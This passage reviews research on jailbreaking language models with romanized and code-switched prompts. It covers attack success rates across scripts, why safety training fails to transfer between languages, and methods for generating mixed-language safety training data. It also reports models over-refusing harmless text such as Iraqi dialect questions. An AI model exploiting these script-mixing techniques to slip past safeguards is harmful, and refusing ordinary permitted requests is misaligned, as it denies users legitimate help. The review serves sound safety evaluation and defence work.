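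For Sarvam 1, a model specialised in Indian languages, the paper gives a jailbreak success rate of 95.9% and an abstention rate of 84.9%. These can't be shares of the same prompts, so the success rate presumably leaves out abstentions. If it does, a model could break the format on most romanized prompts without affecting its success rate.

IndicJR contains 1,860 plainly harmful requests without wrappers, which would allow a much better comparison if results were available for each script. The closest evidence is an example in the introduction, a dangerous request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused in Latin letters. This suggests safer behaviour with romanized text, but it is only one prompt. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop to how models break up unfamiliar spellings, and say the effect depends on the required format and the model. They don't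 conclude that romanized prompts are less dangerous.

### Refusing less and understanding less

The Bangla experiment offers a way to tell safety from confusion, because Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts freely. An appropriate answer is a refusal, a safe redirection, or information that only reduces harm if the prompt is harmful or severe, and a useful reply if it is offensive. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful and severe prompts, and how often it answered offensive ones appropriately.

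| Model | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, romanized | Offensive prompts handled well, Bangla script | Offensive prompts handled well, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
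| TigerLLM (9B) | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |
| Average | 35.8% | 34.0% | 78.3% | 63.3% |

Romanization raised compliance by about five points in four models and lowered it by 16 points in two, so on average it appears to make almost no difference, or even to improve safety slightly. The four models still handled offensive prompts about as well as before, so they seem to have understood the romanized text and refused less often. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, wrote misinformation about a political candidate when asked in romanized Bangla, but refused the same request in Bangla script.

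Command A+ and TigerLLM look very different. Kabir and colleagues take the two models' collapse on offensive prompts as a sign that the models failed to understand the input. The collapse alone isn't conclusive, because a model that had become more cautious would also refuse offensive prompts more often.

Other results make caution an unlikely explanation, at least for Command A+. A more cautious model should refuse harmful prompts more often, but Command A+'s share of appropriate answers fell from 78.6% to 67.1% on harmful prompts and from 83.2% to 71.9% on severe ones. When these prompts were romanized, at least 12.8% of its answers were neither appropriate nor compliant. For TigerLLM the minimum is about 10%, and the other four models show no such gap. When used as a classifier, Command A+ also labelled almost 92% of all romanized prompts safe, which a cautious model would be unlikely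 to do.

The compliance rates are less certain than they look because the two language models that judged each answer agreed on whether it complied only 48.2% of the time, largely because they treated partial and redirecting answers differently. A third model settled the disagreements. The two judges agreed on whether an answer was appropriate 81.9% of the time. Many of the compliant answers were also of limited use to an attacker, since only 5% to 22% of answers to harmful and severe prompts gave material or direct help. Still, the two groups moved far enough in opposite directions to make a single average misleading.

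The effect of romanization also varied with the type of prompt. On MultiJail's translated prompts, it lowered the six models' share of appropriate answers from 83.3% to 64.0%. On BanglaSafe, a set based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, the share was already low at 53.9% and barely changed, to 53.1%. The test included only 108 BanglaSafe prompts, but the results suggest that prompts about harms specific to Bangladesh can get past a model even in their original script.

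### Arabic in Latin letters

Researchers had already seen misunderstanding and unsafe answers rise together in Arabic. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 520 harmful prompts, comparing standard Arabic with a formal transliteration and two versions of Arabizi, the chat spelling that writes Arabic in Latin letters. One version of Arabizi used numbers for some sounds, as many young Arabic speakers do, and the other used only letters. The researchers read the answers themselves and separated refusals from translations, misunderstandings and unsafe answers.

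| Model and form | Refused | Only translated | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard Arabic | 95.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with numbers | 17.1% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without numbers | 32.3% | 11.2% | 46.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 35.8% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, standard Arabic | 99.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
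| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with numbers | 44.8% | 1.4% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without numbers | 60.8% | 1.7% | 32.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 90.2% | 0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers in each of the three forms of Arabic written in Latin letters than in standard Arabic, but translations and misunderstandings replaced most of the lost refusals. Among the Latin forms, it gave more unsafe answers in the ones it understood better, so confusion prevented some unsafe answers. Among answers that were either refusals or unsafe, the unsafe share was under 3% in standard Arabic and between 17% and 25% in Latin letters, so its safeguards had also weakened.

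Better understanding needn't lead to more harm. Claude 3 Sonnet misunderstood few of the transliterated prompts and refused 90% of them, although at least 14% of its refusals cited copyright, which suggests that it didn't always refuse for the right reason. Both models are long out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it records what happened when a model didn't refuse.

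Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) later found the same two kinds of failure in smaller models. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, they gave five models 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in Arabizi. Three of the models refused only 22.9%, 30.0% and 43.8% of the harmful prompts, well below their rates in standard Arabic. The other two, ALLaM and Llama 3, refused 70.0% and 83.8% of the harmful prompts, but also 45.0% and 49.6% of the harmless ones. A test containing only harmful prompts would make these two look fairly safe.

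A model can also refuse harmless text that it understands. *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, reports an example involving dialect rather than script. Claude Fable 5 refused some harmless questions about Iraqi vocabulary as dangerous "cyber" content, yet answered nearly all the others correctly. It refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems in the test refused nothing. A high refusal rate on text in an unfamiliar form is therefore not enough to show that a model is confused.

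### How scoring changes the result

The scoring rule can raise or lower the measured effect of romanization. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. It tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found large increases. For Llama 3.1, the success rate in Hindi rose from 15% in native script to 99% in Latin letters. For Aya, a multilingual model, the rate in Korean rose from 14% to 98%.

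They removed incoherent answers, but their filter checked only an answer's language, length and characters, not whether it addressed the request, so a fluent answer to the wrong question counted as a success. In IndicJR, by contrast, a model that misreads the prompt and claims that the text is missing is counted as refusing. Misreading a prompt can therefore make a model look less safe in the first test and safer in IndicJR.

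Some other results in *Minionese* are hard to explain by the models' behaviour. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change very little. Yet Qwen's attack success rate in Yoruba was 75% for ordinary translation and 0% for the romanized version. The conversion or the scoring may have gone wrong.

Zbib and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can matter. In a sample of answers that human annotators read, 44 answers to harmful prompts contained no effective refusal. Of these, 25 were clearly harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some harmful content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user safely. Counting all 44 as successful attacks would give nearly twice as many successes as counting only the 25 clearly harmful answers. Only ten of the 44 came from Arabizi prompts, too few to show how the proportions differ for Arabizi. The automatic judge was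 also less reliable on Arabizi, matching the annotators on 77.5% of answers, compared with at least 87.5% for the other forms.

### Partial understanding

Current models often understand romanized text, but less reliably than English. Das and colleagues tested 19 models on seven tasks in romanized mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. With the heaviest mixing, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.2% accuracy, compared with 68.7% in English, and the small Mistral-3B averaged 19.7%, compared with 37.2%. Most models scored below 50% at detecting toxic text. These figures don't separate the effect of romanization from the effects of language and mixing.

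*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, warns that tests may overestimate a model's ability to refuse because that ability is so closely connected to language ability. Command A+'s apparent gain of 14 points could easily disappear if the model understood romanized Bangla as well as it understands Bangla script.

A model can also interpret a message correctly but act on it wrongly. Khullar and colleagues had models judge the urgency of the messages to the Indian health service, and performance was on average 8.6% worse for romanized messages than for those in native script. The models' reasoning often described the patient's symptoms correctly, but their final decisions were less reliable. The four models that complied more with romanized Bangla may similarly interpret the request correctly but fail to refuse it as they would in Bangla script.

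## Why protection learned in one language can fail on a mixture

A model that refuses a request in both English and Hindi may still answer it in a mixture of the two. Researchers have proposed four reasons:

- Unfamiliar spelling may break words into pieces that the model rarely saw in training.
- The model may represent a mixed sentence differently from the same sentence in either language.
- Harmful words may influence the answer less when the words around them change language.
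- The model may have learned less about safety in languages with little training text.

Each explanation calls for different training data, so a developer who relies on the wrong explanation could add thousands of examples and see little improvement.

### Tokenization

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed list. The table uses a tiny invented list to show how this might work for the Hindi word for "renewal" in the passport request. Real lists have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries and would split the word differently.

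| Form | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | नवीनीकरण | नवीन + ी + करण |
| Romanized | navinikaran | nav + in + ik + aran |
| Romanized, with vowels dropped | nvinikrn | n + vin + ik + rn |

The Devanagari tokens include the words for "new" and "making", which carry much of the meaning. The Latin tokens are fragments that also occur in unrelated English words, and the two romanized spellings share only "ik". Safety examples in Devanagari therefore don't train the model directly on the tokens in the other two rows.

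Native script isn't always easier for a model, though. Computers store each Devanagari character as three bytes and each plain Latin letter as one, so this word takes 24 bytes in Devanagari and 11 in Latin letters. A tokenizer with few Hindi entries may have to split the Devanagari form into single bytes, which produces more tokens than it would need for the romanized form.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri looked for signs of this in IndicJR by correlating the change in jailbreak success after romanization with several features of the text. The correlation was 0.31 for the share of Latin letters and −0.32 for bytes per character, which are almost the same measurement because Latin letters use fewer bytes. Tokens per character, the most direct measure of how finely a tokenizer splits the text, had a correlation of only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. When they compared native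 script with text that alternates scripts, the number of script changes had no significant correlation.

The direction of the correlation is also puzzling, because romanization lowered jailbreak success on average, yet the positive correlation suggests that success fell less where the share of Latin letters rose most. Because the "jailbreaks" were nearly all harmless tasks, even a strong correlation wouldn't explain why models answer harmful prompts. These figures are weak evidence that tokenization is a cause.

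The Bangla experiment by Kabir and colleagues fits the explanation better. Mixing in foreign words, which should have left most tokens unchanged, barely raised the unsafe-as-safe rate. Romanization changed nearly all tokens and raised the rate much more.

If tokenization is the main cause, romanized examples should help, provided they include the many spellings people use. Examples from a single automatic romanization system would mostly teach the model that system's spelling. More translations in native script should not help, and neither should mixed prompts that keep every word in its usual script.

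### How models represent mixed sentences

A model can learn that two strings mean the same thing even if they share no tokens. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, even in different languages. This similarity can help a model apply what it learns in English to Hindi.

In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixed sentences have this advantage. They studied encoders, which produce representations and often serve as the basis for classifiers. They assembled 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and a romanized mixture of the two. For each test sentence, they checked whether the closest of eleven candidates in another version was its true counterpart. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

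The table shows the percentage of correct matches for XLM-R, an encoder trained on about a hundred languages, and for three versions with further training. Each figure comes from the encoder's last layer and is the average of the two directions of comparison.

| Encoder | English and Hindi | English and mixed | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original XLM-R | 56.6 | 50.6 | 39.4 |
| Further trained on romanized mixed text | 21.3 | 68.5 | 20.3 |
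| The same, then trained on matching triples | 72.9 | 85.6 | 63.2 |
| Further trained on mixed text that keeps Devanagari | 84.1 | 89.7 | 75.3 |

In the original encoder, mixed sentences are less closely aligned with English than Hindi sentences are, and even less closely aligned with Hindi. Training on romanized mixtures brought mixed sentences closer to English but badly weakened the alignment between English and Hindi, which Mazumder and colleagues describe as a trade-off. The trade-off can be avoided, since the version trained on text that kept Devanagari (last row) improved on all three comparisons.

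Training on matching triples more than repaired the damage, raising all three scores above those of the original encoder. It adds a penalty to the encoder's usual training objective:

total loss = usual loss + 0.05 × average distance between the three versions

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two representations, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. The encoder reduces the penalty by giving the English, Hindi and mixed versions of a sentence similar representations.

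Mixed text may be less isolated than the last layer's results suggest. When Mazumder and colleagues averaged the results over all of XLM-R's layers, the three comparisons fell between 66% and 69%. Most of the Hindi sentences also came from a machine translation system, so they may match the English more literally than a person's mixed sentence does. The experiment didn't test refusals. The closest task was hate-speech detection, where training on triples raised XLM-R's cross-language consistency score from 0.63 to 0.67.

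If this explanation is right, examples that give the same request in English, native-script Hindi and mixed form, all with the same label, should help more than separate translations. The model already links English and Hindi more strongly than it links either one to the mixed form. Adding only romanized mixtures could even weaken the protection the model gained from Hindi translations.

### Which words influence the answer

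Banerjee and colleagues looked at individual words. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's answer. It moves in small steps from a blank input to the real prompt and adds up each word's effect along the way. They then ranked the words by influence and calculated how far each one fell when the prompt became mixed:

loss of influence = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed prompt)

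A word that drops from first to fourth place has a loss of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A drop from tenth to twentieth gives only 0.05, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the few most influential words.

In one example, Mistral declined an English question which assumed that immigrants damage historic sites, but accepted the premise in a Hindi-English version. On a separate scale from 0 to 1, the influence of the word for "damage" fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 for the Hindi "nuksan". "Immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and "deface" from 0.79 to 0.28, although both words stayed in English. A word may therefore lose influence when only its surroundings change language. (The paper's text gives the same three English scores for words from a different question, so one of the examples may be mislabelled.)

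The same pattern appeared more widely. Harmful words lost the most influence when the English answer was safe and the mixed one was harmful. Their influence changed little when both answers were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model no longer recognised the danger. But integrated gradients measures each word's influence on the answer the model gave, and refusals and compliant answers probably depend on different words. The loss of influence could therefore be a result of the changed answer, not its cause.

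Banerjee and colleagues' word-replacement experiment is a more direct test, because they changed the words and measured how the model responded. Translating fairly neutral words led to many more unsafe answers than translating the most toxic ones, and they infer that the context of a harmful word matters more than the word itself. But translation may also have changed what some questions meant. In one example, "psychopaths" became the Bengali "pagol" ("mad person"), and the model answered a question about mad people. If many toxic words became milder in this way, milder questions partly explain why translating toxic words led to fewer unsafe answers.

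If harmful words lose influence because of the words around them, the most useful examples would be complete mixed-language sentences with varied contexts, paired with their English originals. A glossary of harmful words in each language would be much less useful, since "deface" lost influence even though it wasn't translated.

### Languages with little training text

Models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and their ability to refuse may depend on the amount. Ifebi and colleagues divided 18 languages into four tiers by how much training text was available. When they translated whole prompts, the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 was about 8% in the top tier, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, and over 70% in the bottom two. The rate reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Some of the increase probably comes from confused answers, which their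 scoring can count as successes.

The amount of text doesn't fully explain the rates. Swahili is in the third tier with Hindi, but its rate on Aya was 95%, even though Aya's rates otherwise rose fairly gently from tier to tier. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that a model can become fluent in a language without its safety training becoming as effective in that language.

They also tested whether the models fail to detect harm or detect it without refusing. For each of 385 harmful prompts, they wrote a harmless twin with similar structure and length. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart using only the model's internal numbers. The probe's score, known as AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It was at least 0.85 for languages in the top three tiers, so these numbers distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones even in languages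 where the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the score fell almost to chance in the later layers.

To study refusal, Ifebi and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers for English prompts it refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. The result is a "refusal direction", and in their account a model refuses when a prompt lies far enough along it. Harmful prompts in languages with less training text often fell short of that point. This suggests that a model can have information about harm without acting on it. The evidence is indirect, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, and the researchers didn't alter the internal numbers to see whether refusals returned.

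Their analysis also used only fully translated prompts. They propose that code-switching works differently, by disrupting how a model identifies the language, but they did not examine the model's internal numbers for mixed prompts.

Another possible explanation for some models is that they don't understand the mixed prompts. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, gave "confused" answers to about 30% of mixed harmful prompts. A test that sorted answers only into safe and unsafe would have rated the model 96% safe.

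The right training data would therefore depend on the language. If the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in a language, refusal examples in that language should help, and ordinary translations may be enough. For languages where it doesn't, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the model first needs more general text, because refusal examples alone might only teach it to decline text it can't interpret. More English safety data should help little in either case.

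### Which part of the sentence is foreign

Two prompts can mix the same two languages but differ in which part is foreign. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They split each harmful request into a request phrase, which tells the model what to produce, and a harmful phrase, which gives the subject. In a harmless equivalent, the request phrase is in Spanish in "Escribe una guía on how to renew a passport", and the subject is in Spanish in "Write a guide on how to renovar un pasaporte".

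The researchers translated the request phrase, the harmful phrase, or both into Spanish or Chinese and left the rest in English. Of the 300 requests they sampled, 190 passed their checks in every version. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused when the request phrase was translated than when the harmful phrase was, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
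|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Three of the four differences on Gemini and DeepSeek look significant on their own. But the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to get a significant result by chance, and none of the four remained significant after the correction Zhou and colleagues had planned for this. The Spanish result on Mistral remained significant after a broader correction covering twelve tests, and a second judge model gave a similar difference of 12.1 points. However, the researchers added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini only after seeing the first results, so the finding needs a repeat on new prompts.

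The rates of unsafe answers show more clearly what happened in Spanish.

| Model | All English | Request phrase in Spanish | Harmful phrase in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |

On Gemini and Mistral, translating only the request phrase made almost no difference, while translating the harmful phrase alone had about the same effect as translating both. Chinese on Mistral was an exception. Unsafe answers rose to 18.9% with the request phrase in Chinese and to 19.5% with the harmful phrase in Chinese, so the small difference for Chinese in the first table doesn't mean Mistral handled Chinese safely.

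Spanish uses Latin letters and is one of the languages with the most training text, so neither unfamiliar tokens nor a shortage of data easily explains Mistral's result. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the differences on Gemini, the only model that Zhou and colleagues checked for it. When they kept only requests that Gemini could interpret correctly in both versions, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Length is harder to rule out because the harmful phrases in Chinese averaged 14.3 characters and the request phrases 6.1, so translating the harmful phrase also put more foreign text in the prompt. The comparisons also leave out prompts written entirely in Spanish or Chinese, which would show whether mixing languages is worse than translating the whole prompt.

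Ifebi and colleagues had already tried translating only the harmful part. They compared each harmful prompt with its harmless twin and translated only the words that differed. If the twins were "Write a letter thanking a neighbour" and "Write a letter teasing a neighbour", they would translate only "thanking" or "teasing". Attack success on Llama 3.1 was 82% with Yoruba words and 85% with Zulu words, lower than the 100% and 97% for full translations.

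The results are also hard to interpret. For a model that can't process the Yoruba words, the prompt is an English request for a letter with a few unknown words. The model may write a harmless letter, which the scoring would count as a successful attack. Ifebi and colleagues also never translated the shared words while leaving the harmful ones in English, so they can't show that the position of the foreign words matters.

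Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the most useful training examples have the harmful phrase in the other language, and that translating only the opening request would teach a model little. Banerjee and colleagues' replacement experiment suggests the opposite, since translating the most toxic words led to fewer unsafe answers than translating neutral ones. The two experiments used different models and kinds of harm, and one translated single words while the other translated whole phrases. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, a training set should include some examples with the harmful words translated and some with other parts translated. Some models may gain little from either kind, since GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the harmful requests in every version.

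## Building synthetic mixed-language training prompts

Labelled mixed-language attacks are scarce, so developers make them from existing labelled prompts, called seeds. They change some of a seed's words or letters and give the new version the seed's label. A language model can write the mixture, or a program can swap individual words, insert translated phrases into a template, or change only the script. These methods give the developer different amounts of control over the mixture, and some produce much more natural text than others.

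### Asking a language model to write the mixture

Yoo and colleagues made their ten-language mixtures this way, giving GPT-4o a definition of code-switching and MultiJail's human translations. The translations supply good vocabulary in every language, but the developer controls little beyond the list of languages, and GPT-4o often left out several of those. The developer also doesn't choose which words the model changes, and the model may rephrase the rest.

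Most collections of attacks exist only in English. To extend the method to them, Yoo and colleagues had a model translate an English prompt into ten languages and then combine the translations. This needs no human translators, but the model translates into formal language, so the training set may contain little of the slang that attackers use.

The instructions given to the model affect the quality of the text it generates. Gupta and colleagues cite experiments in which giving the model a formal definition of code-mixing worked better than telling it to act as a bilingual speaker. Allowing switches only at certain points in the grammar, such as around noun phrases, also made the text sound more natural. A rigid rule, such as replacing every noun with its English translation, guarantees a certain amount of mixing but tends to make the text sound stiff.

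To create TukaBench's mixed prompts, Akinode and colleagues relied on three examples per language from a bilingual speaker. Each example gave the language model AfriqueQwen-8B an English prompt, its full translation and a natural mixed version. The examples show the model how particular speakers mix their languages, which a general definition cannot do. But correcting the output by hand is slow, and it involved 2,058 prompts across six languages. They say they left isiXhosa out of the mixed set because they lacked time to check it.

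### Swapping words by translation and alignment

Kabir and colleagues made their mixed Bangla prompts by replacing individual words. For each prompt, they chose English, Hindi or Urdu and translated the whole prompt into it with NLLB-200, a translation model for about 200 languages. They then used a program called SimAlign to match words in the Bangla original with words in the translation. Finally, they replaced a random selection of the matched Bangla words with their translations, leaving the word order unchanged.

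The target rate, drawn at random between 0.35 and 0.50 for each prompt, applies only to words that have a match:

words replaced ≈ target rate × matched words

realized rate = words replaced / all words

The rule is easier to follow in English and Spanish. Take the ten-word request "Please tell me how to renew my old passport online." In Spanish it is "Por favor, dime cómo renovar mi pasaporte antiguo en línea." Because "dime" means "tell me" and "renovar" means "to renew", suppose the program finds no separate match for "me" or "to". That leaves eight matched words. With a target rate of 0.4, the rule gives 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the program replaces three words. If it picks "tell", "old" and "passport", the result is:

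"Please dime me how to renew my antiguo pasaporte online."

The realized rate is 3/10, or 0.3. It falls below the target because the two unmatched words count towards the sentence's length but cannot change. In the Bangla test set, the realized rate averaged 0.40 against an average target of 0.425, which suggests that about 94% of the words had a match.

The example also shows two ways this can go wrong. The request now contains "me" twice, because "dime" already means "tell me". "Antiguo" means "old" after a noun but usually "former" before one, so the user seems to be asking about a former passport.

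One of the harmless examples in the Bangla set has a worse error. A customer who is unhappy with a product's durability asks how to get help from the seller. In the mixed version, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for", apparently because it matched the Bangla word with the wrong part of "ask for help". The word "seller" has also lost the ending that Bangla grammar requires. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't follow the grammar of natural code-switching, and they didn't check the mixed prompts by hand.

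The inserted words keep their usual script, so a single prompt can combine Bangla letters with Devanagari or Arabic ones. Someone typing this on a phone would have to switch keyboards mid-sentence.

The method is still attractive because it requires few resources and the developer knows exactly how many words changed. Gupta and colleagues recommend replacing whole matched phrases, or only certain parts of speech, to preserve the grammar. For example, replacing all of "ask for help" would probably have avoided the mistake in the customer's question.

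### Translating marked phrases into a template

A template lets the developer decide which part of a request changes language. Zhou and colleagues had three language models mark the request phrase and the harmful phrase by copying them exactly from each prompt. The researchers accepted a phrase's boundaries when two of the three models agreed. Google's translation service then translated each phrase separately, and a program inserted the translations into the original English sentence.

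The harmless request "Write a guide on how to renew a passport" would become a template with a gap on each side of "on how to". Filling each gap in English, Spanish or Chinese gives nine versions, including the original. The researchers also added full Spanish and Chinese translations, which makes 11 versions per request. Because no language model rewrites the sentence, they can trace every word to the original prompt or a translation.

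The method only suits requests that divide cleanly into two phrases. The models agreed on both phrases for 245 of 300 harmful prompts but only 60 of 100 harmless ones, so the method discards a larger share of the harmless examples, which training also needs. The resulting prompts also always use English grammar, so the method is a poor source of ordinary Hinglish such as "Main apna passport kaise renew karun?"

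Zhou and colleagues tested whether translating a phrase without the rest of its sentence causes mistakes. They translated the phrases back into English and measured how similar the spelling was to the original. For Chinese, the similarity was 0.787 for separate phrases and 0.794 for whole sentences. For Spanish, it was 0.887 and 0.895. Neither difference was statistically significant, though similar spelling is only a rough sign that the meaning is the same.

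### Changing only the script

Transliteration keeps the words and their order but writes them in another alphabet. Kabir and colleagues used a translation model for Indian languages and told it to change only the script. The results contain no Bangla letters, and the average length remains 23.6 words.

This method is the least likely to change the request in the prompt, but it loses some information. Bangla script distinguishes long vowels from short ones and has several letters that people romanize as "s". Latin spelling often drops these distinctions, so different Bangla words can look alike.

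The larger problem for training is that each prompt has only one romanized spelling, while people use many. A developer could ask for several spellings of each prompt, including some without vowels, and have speakers check that they look plausible.

Transliteration can also follow word replacement. Inserting English words into a Bangla prompt and then romanizing the remaining Bangla would produce the romanized mixture that the Bangla dataset lacks.

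### Choosing which mixtures to make

The number of possible mixtures grows quickly. Yoo and colleagues used even-sized sets drawn from MultiJail's ten languages:

| Languages in the mixture | Possible sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 |
| 4 | 210 |
| 6 | 210 |
| 8 | 45 |
| 10 | 1 |
| Total | 511 |

Making one prompt from each set for all 315 seeds gives 511 × 315 = 160,965 prompts. Including the odd-sized sets of three or more would nearly double the total, to 319,095. These prompts may be useful for testing how the number of languages affects a model, but as training data they would repeat the same 315 requests hundreds of times. Adding seeds would probably teach the model more than adding mixtures of the same ones.

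One way to choose mixtures is to copy how people write, which usually means two languages, often including English, and Latin letters wherever speakers prefer them. Mixing English with each of the other nine MultiJail languages would require only 2,835 prompts. The script should differ by language, since the Indian health service's users romanized Hindi much more often than Marathi. Another form that seems common, based on the Korean-English chatbot logs, is a passage in one language followed by an instruction in the other.

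Good figures on how people mix languages are hard to find, and developers sometimes choose the share of each inserted language without them. In the Bangla set, 60% of the mixed prompts contain English words, 25% Hindi and 15% Urdu, but Kabir and colleagues cite no usage data for these shares. The exact shares may have little effect on how difficult the prompts are. The six language models' average macro-F1 fell by 2.6 points with English words, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu. Replacing more than 46% of a prompt's words rather than fewer than 38% also made little difference. But few of the prompts were lightly mixed, so the results don't show what happens when only one or two words change.

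The alternative is to generate more of the prompts that the current model handles badly. The attack experiments by Yoo and colleagues suggest that these would be mixtures of many languages, especially rare ones. Training on such prompts could correct the most errors, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the ways ordinary people write.

Choosing mixtures by where the model fails has risks, though. The opposite results from the ten-language prompts and TukaBench suggest that the failures depend on the model and the kind of mixture. Attackers can also switch to a mixture the developer hasn't tried. Almost nobody writes in eight languages at once, so a classifier trained on many such attacks could easily learn to treat unusual mixing as a sign of harm.

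A reasonable compromise is to base most of the set on real usage and add a smaller group of difficult mixtures, with safe and unsafe prompts in both. The best proportions are unknown, and neither Kabir and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues compared the two approaches as sources of training data.

Developers also need to measure how much mixing they get. One measure is the switch-point fraction, the share of boundaries between neighbouring words at which the language changes. "Main apna passport kaise renew karun?" has five boundaries. If "passport" counts as English, the language changes at four of them and the fraction is 0.8. If it counts as a Hindi word borrowed from English, the language changes at only two and the fraction is 0.4. The label given to a single loanword can double the result, so the figure is most useful for comparing prompts that the same program has labelled.

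### How natural the generated text is

Native speakers notice large differences in the naturalness of code-switched text, although Yoo and colleagues argue that naturalness matters less for such text because it is inherently incomplete. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mix English with 12 other languages. For four of these languages, including Hindi and Urdu, they produced text in both native script and Latin letters. Native speakers of each language rated versions of 100 factual questions from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

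| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Switch words at random | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 |

(Three of these averages are about 0.1 lower than the scores for the separate languages imply, but the best and worst methods stay the same.)

GPT-5.2 preserved meaning better than it imitated bilingual speakers, and its text sounded most natural when it put English words into the other language's grammar. This is a reason to avoid templates that always keep English grammar. However, models scored slightly higher with English grammar. On the full set of questions, 11 models averaged an F1 of 14.9 with English grammar, 14.4 with the other language's grammar, and 16.9 on the original English. A developer who kept whichever version a model understood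 best could therefore end up with less natural prompts.

Quality varies greatly by language. Even with the best instruction, naturalness ranged from 4.93 for Hindi in Devanagari to 2.70 for both Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia, and Urdu in its own script. Each language had its own raters, so differences in strictness may explain part of this range. Toba Batak's scores for naturalness and accuracy are also identical under three of the four instructions, so its raters may not have judged the two separately.

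Romanizing the text raised the naturalness score from 2.70 to 4.12 for Urdu and from 3.15 to 3.97 for Marathi. For Hindi it lowered the score from 4.93 to 4.54, even though the raters said Latin letters dominate in informal Hindi-English writing. The amount of mixing also varied by language. When GPT-5.2 kept the other language's grammar, the switch-point fraction was 0.09 for Japanese and 0.43 for Toba Batak, though part of this difference may come from how software divides each language into words.

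Winata and colleagues used harmless questions, so their ratings may be higher than safety data would receive. A model asked to mix languages in a harmful prompt might refuse, or soften the request without flagging the change.

### Checking the generated prompts

Word replacement can remove the harmful part of a request but leave the prompt labeled "unsafe", and training on that prompt teaches a classifier to block something harmless. The usual way to check that the intent survives is to compare the new prompt with its seed. It also helps to have a speaker of the languages label the new prompt without seeing the seed, because someone who knows the original may fill in a missing meaning. These checks matter even more when the labels have several grades, since a milder word can move a prompt from "severe" to "harmful" without making it safe.

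The generator may also refuse the task. Akinode and colleagues report that proprietary language models often refused to translate safety-sensitive prompts, which is one reason they used AfriqueQwen-8B for Yorùbá. Refusals were rarer in a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, where GPT-4o declined to translate only one of 300 harmful prompts into Chinese and Google's translation service completed every phrase. A pipeline should still check for refusals, because a program could save the refusal as the new prompt and label it "unsafe".

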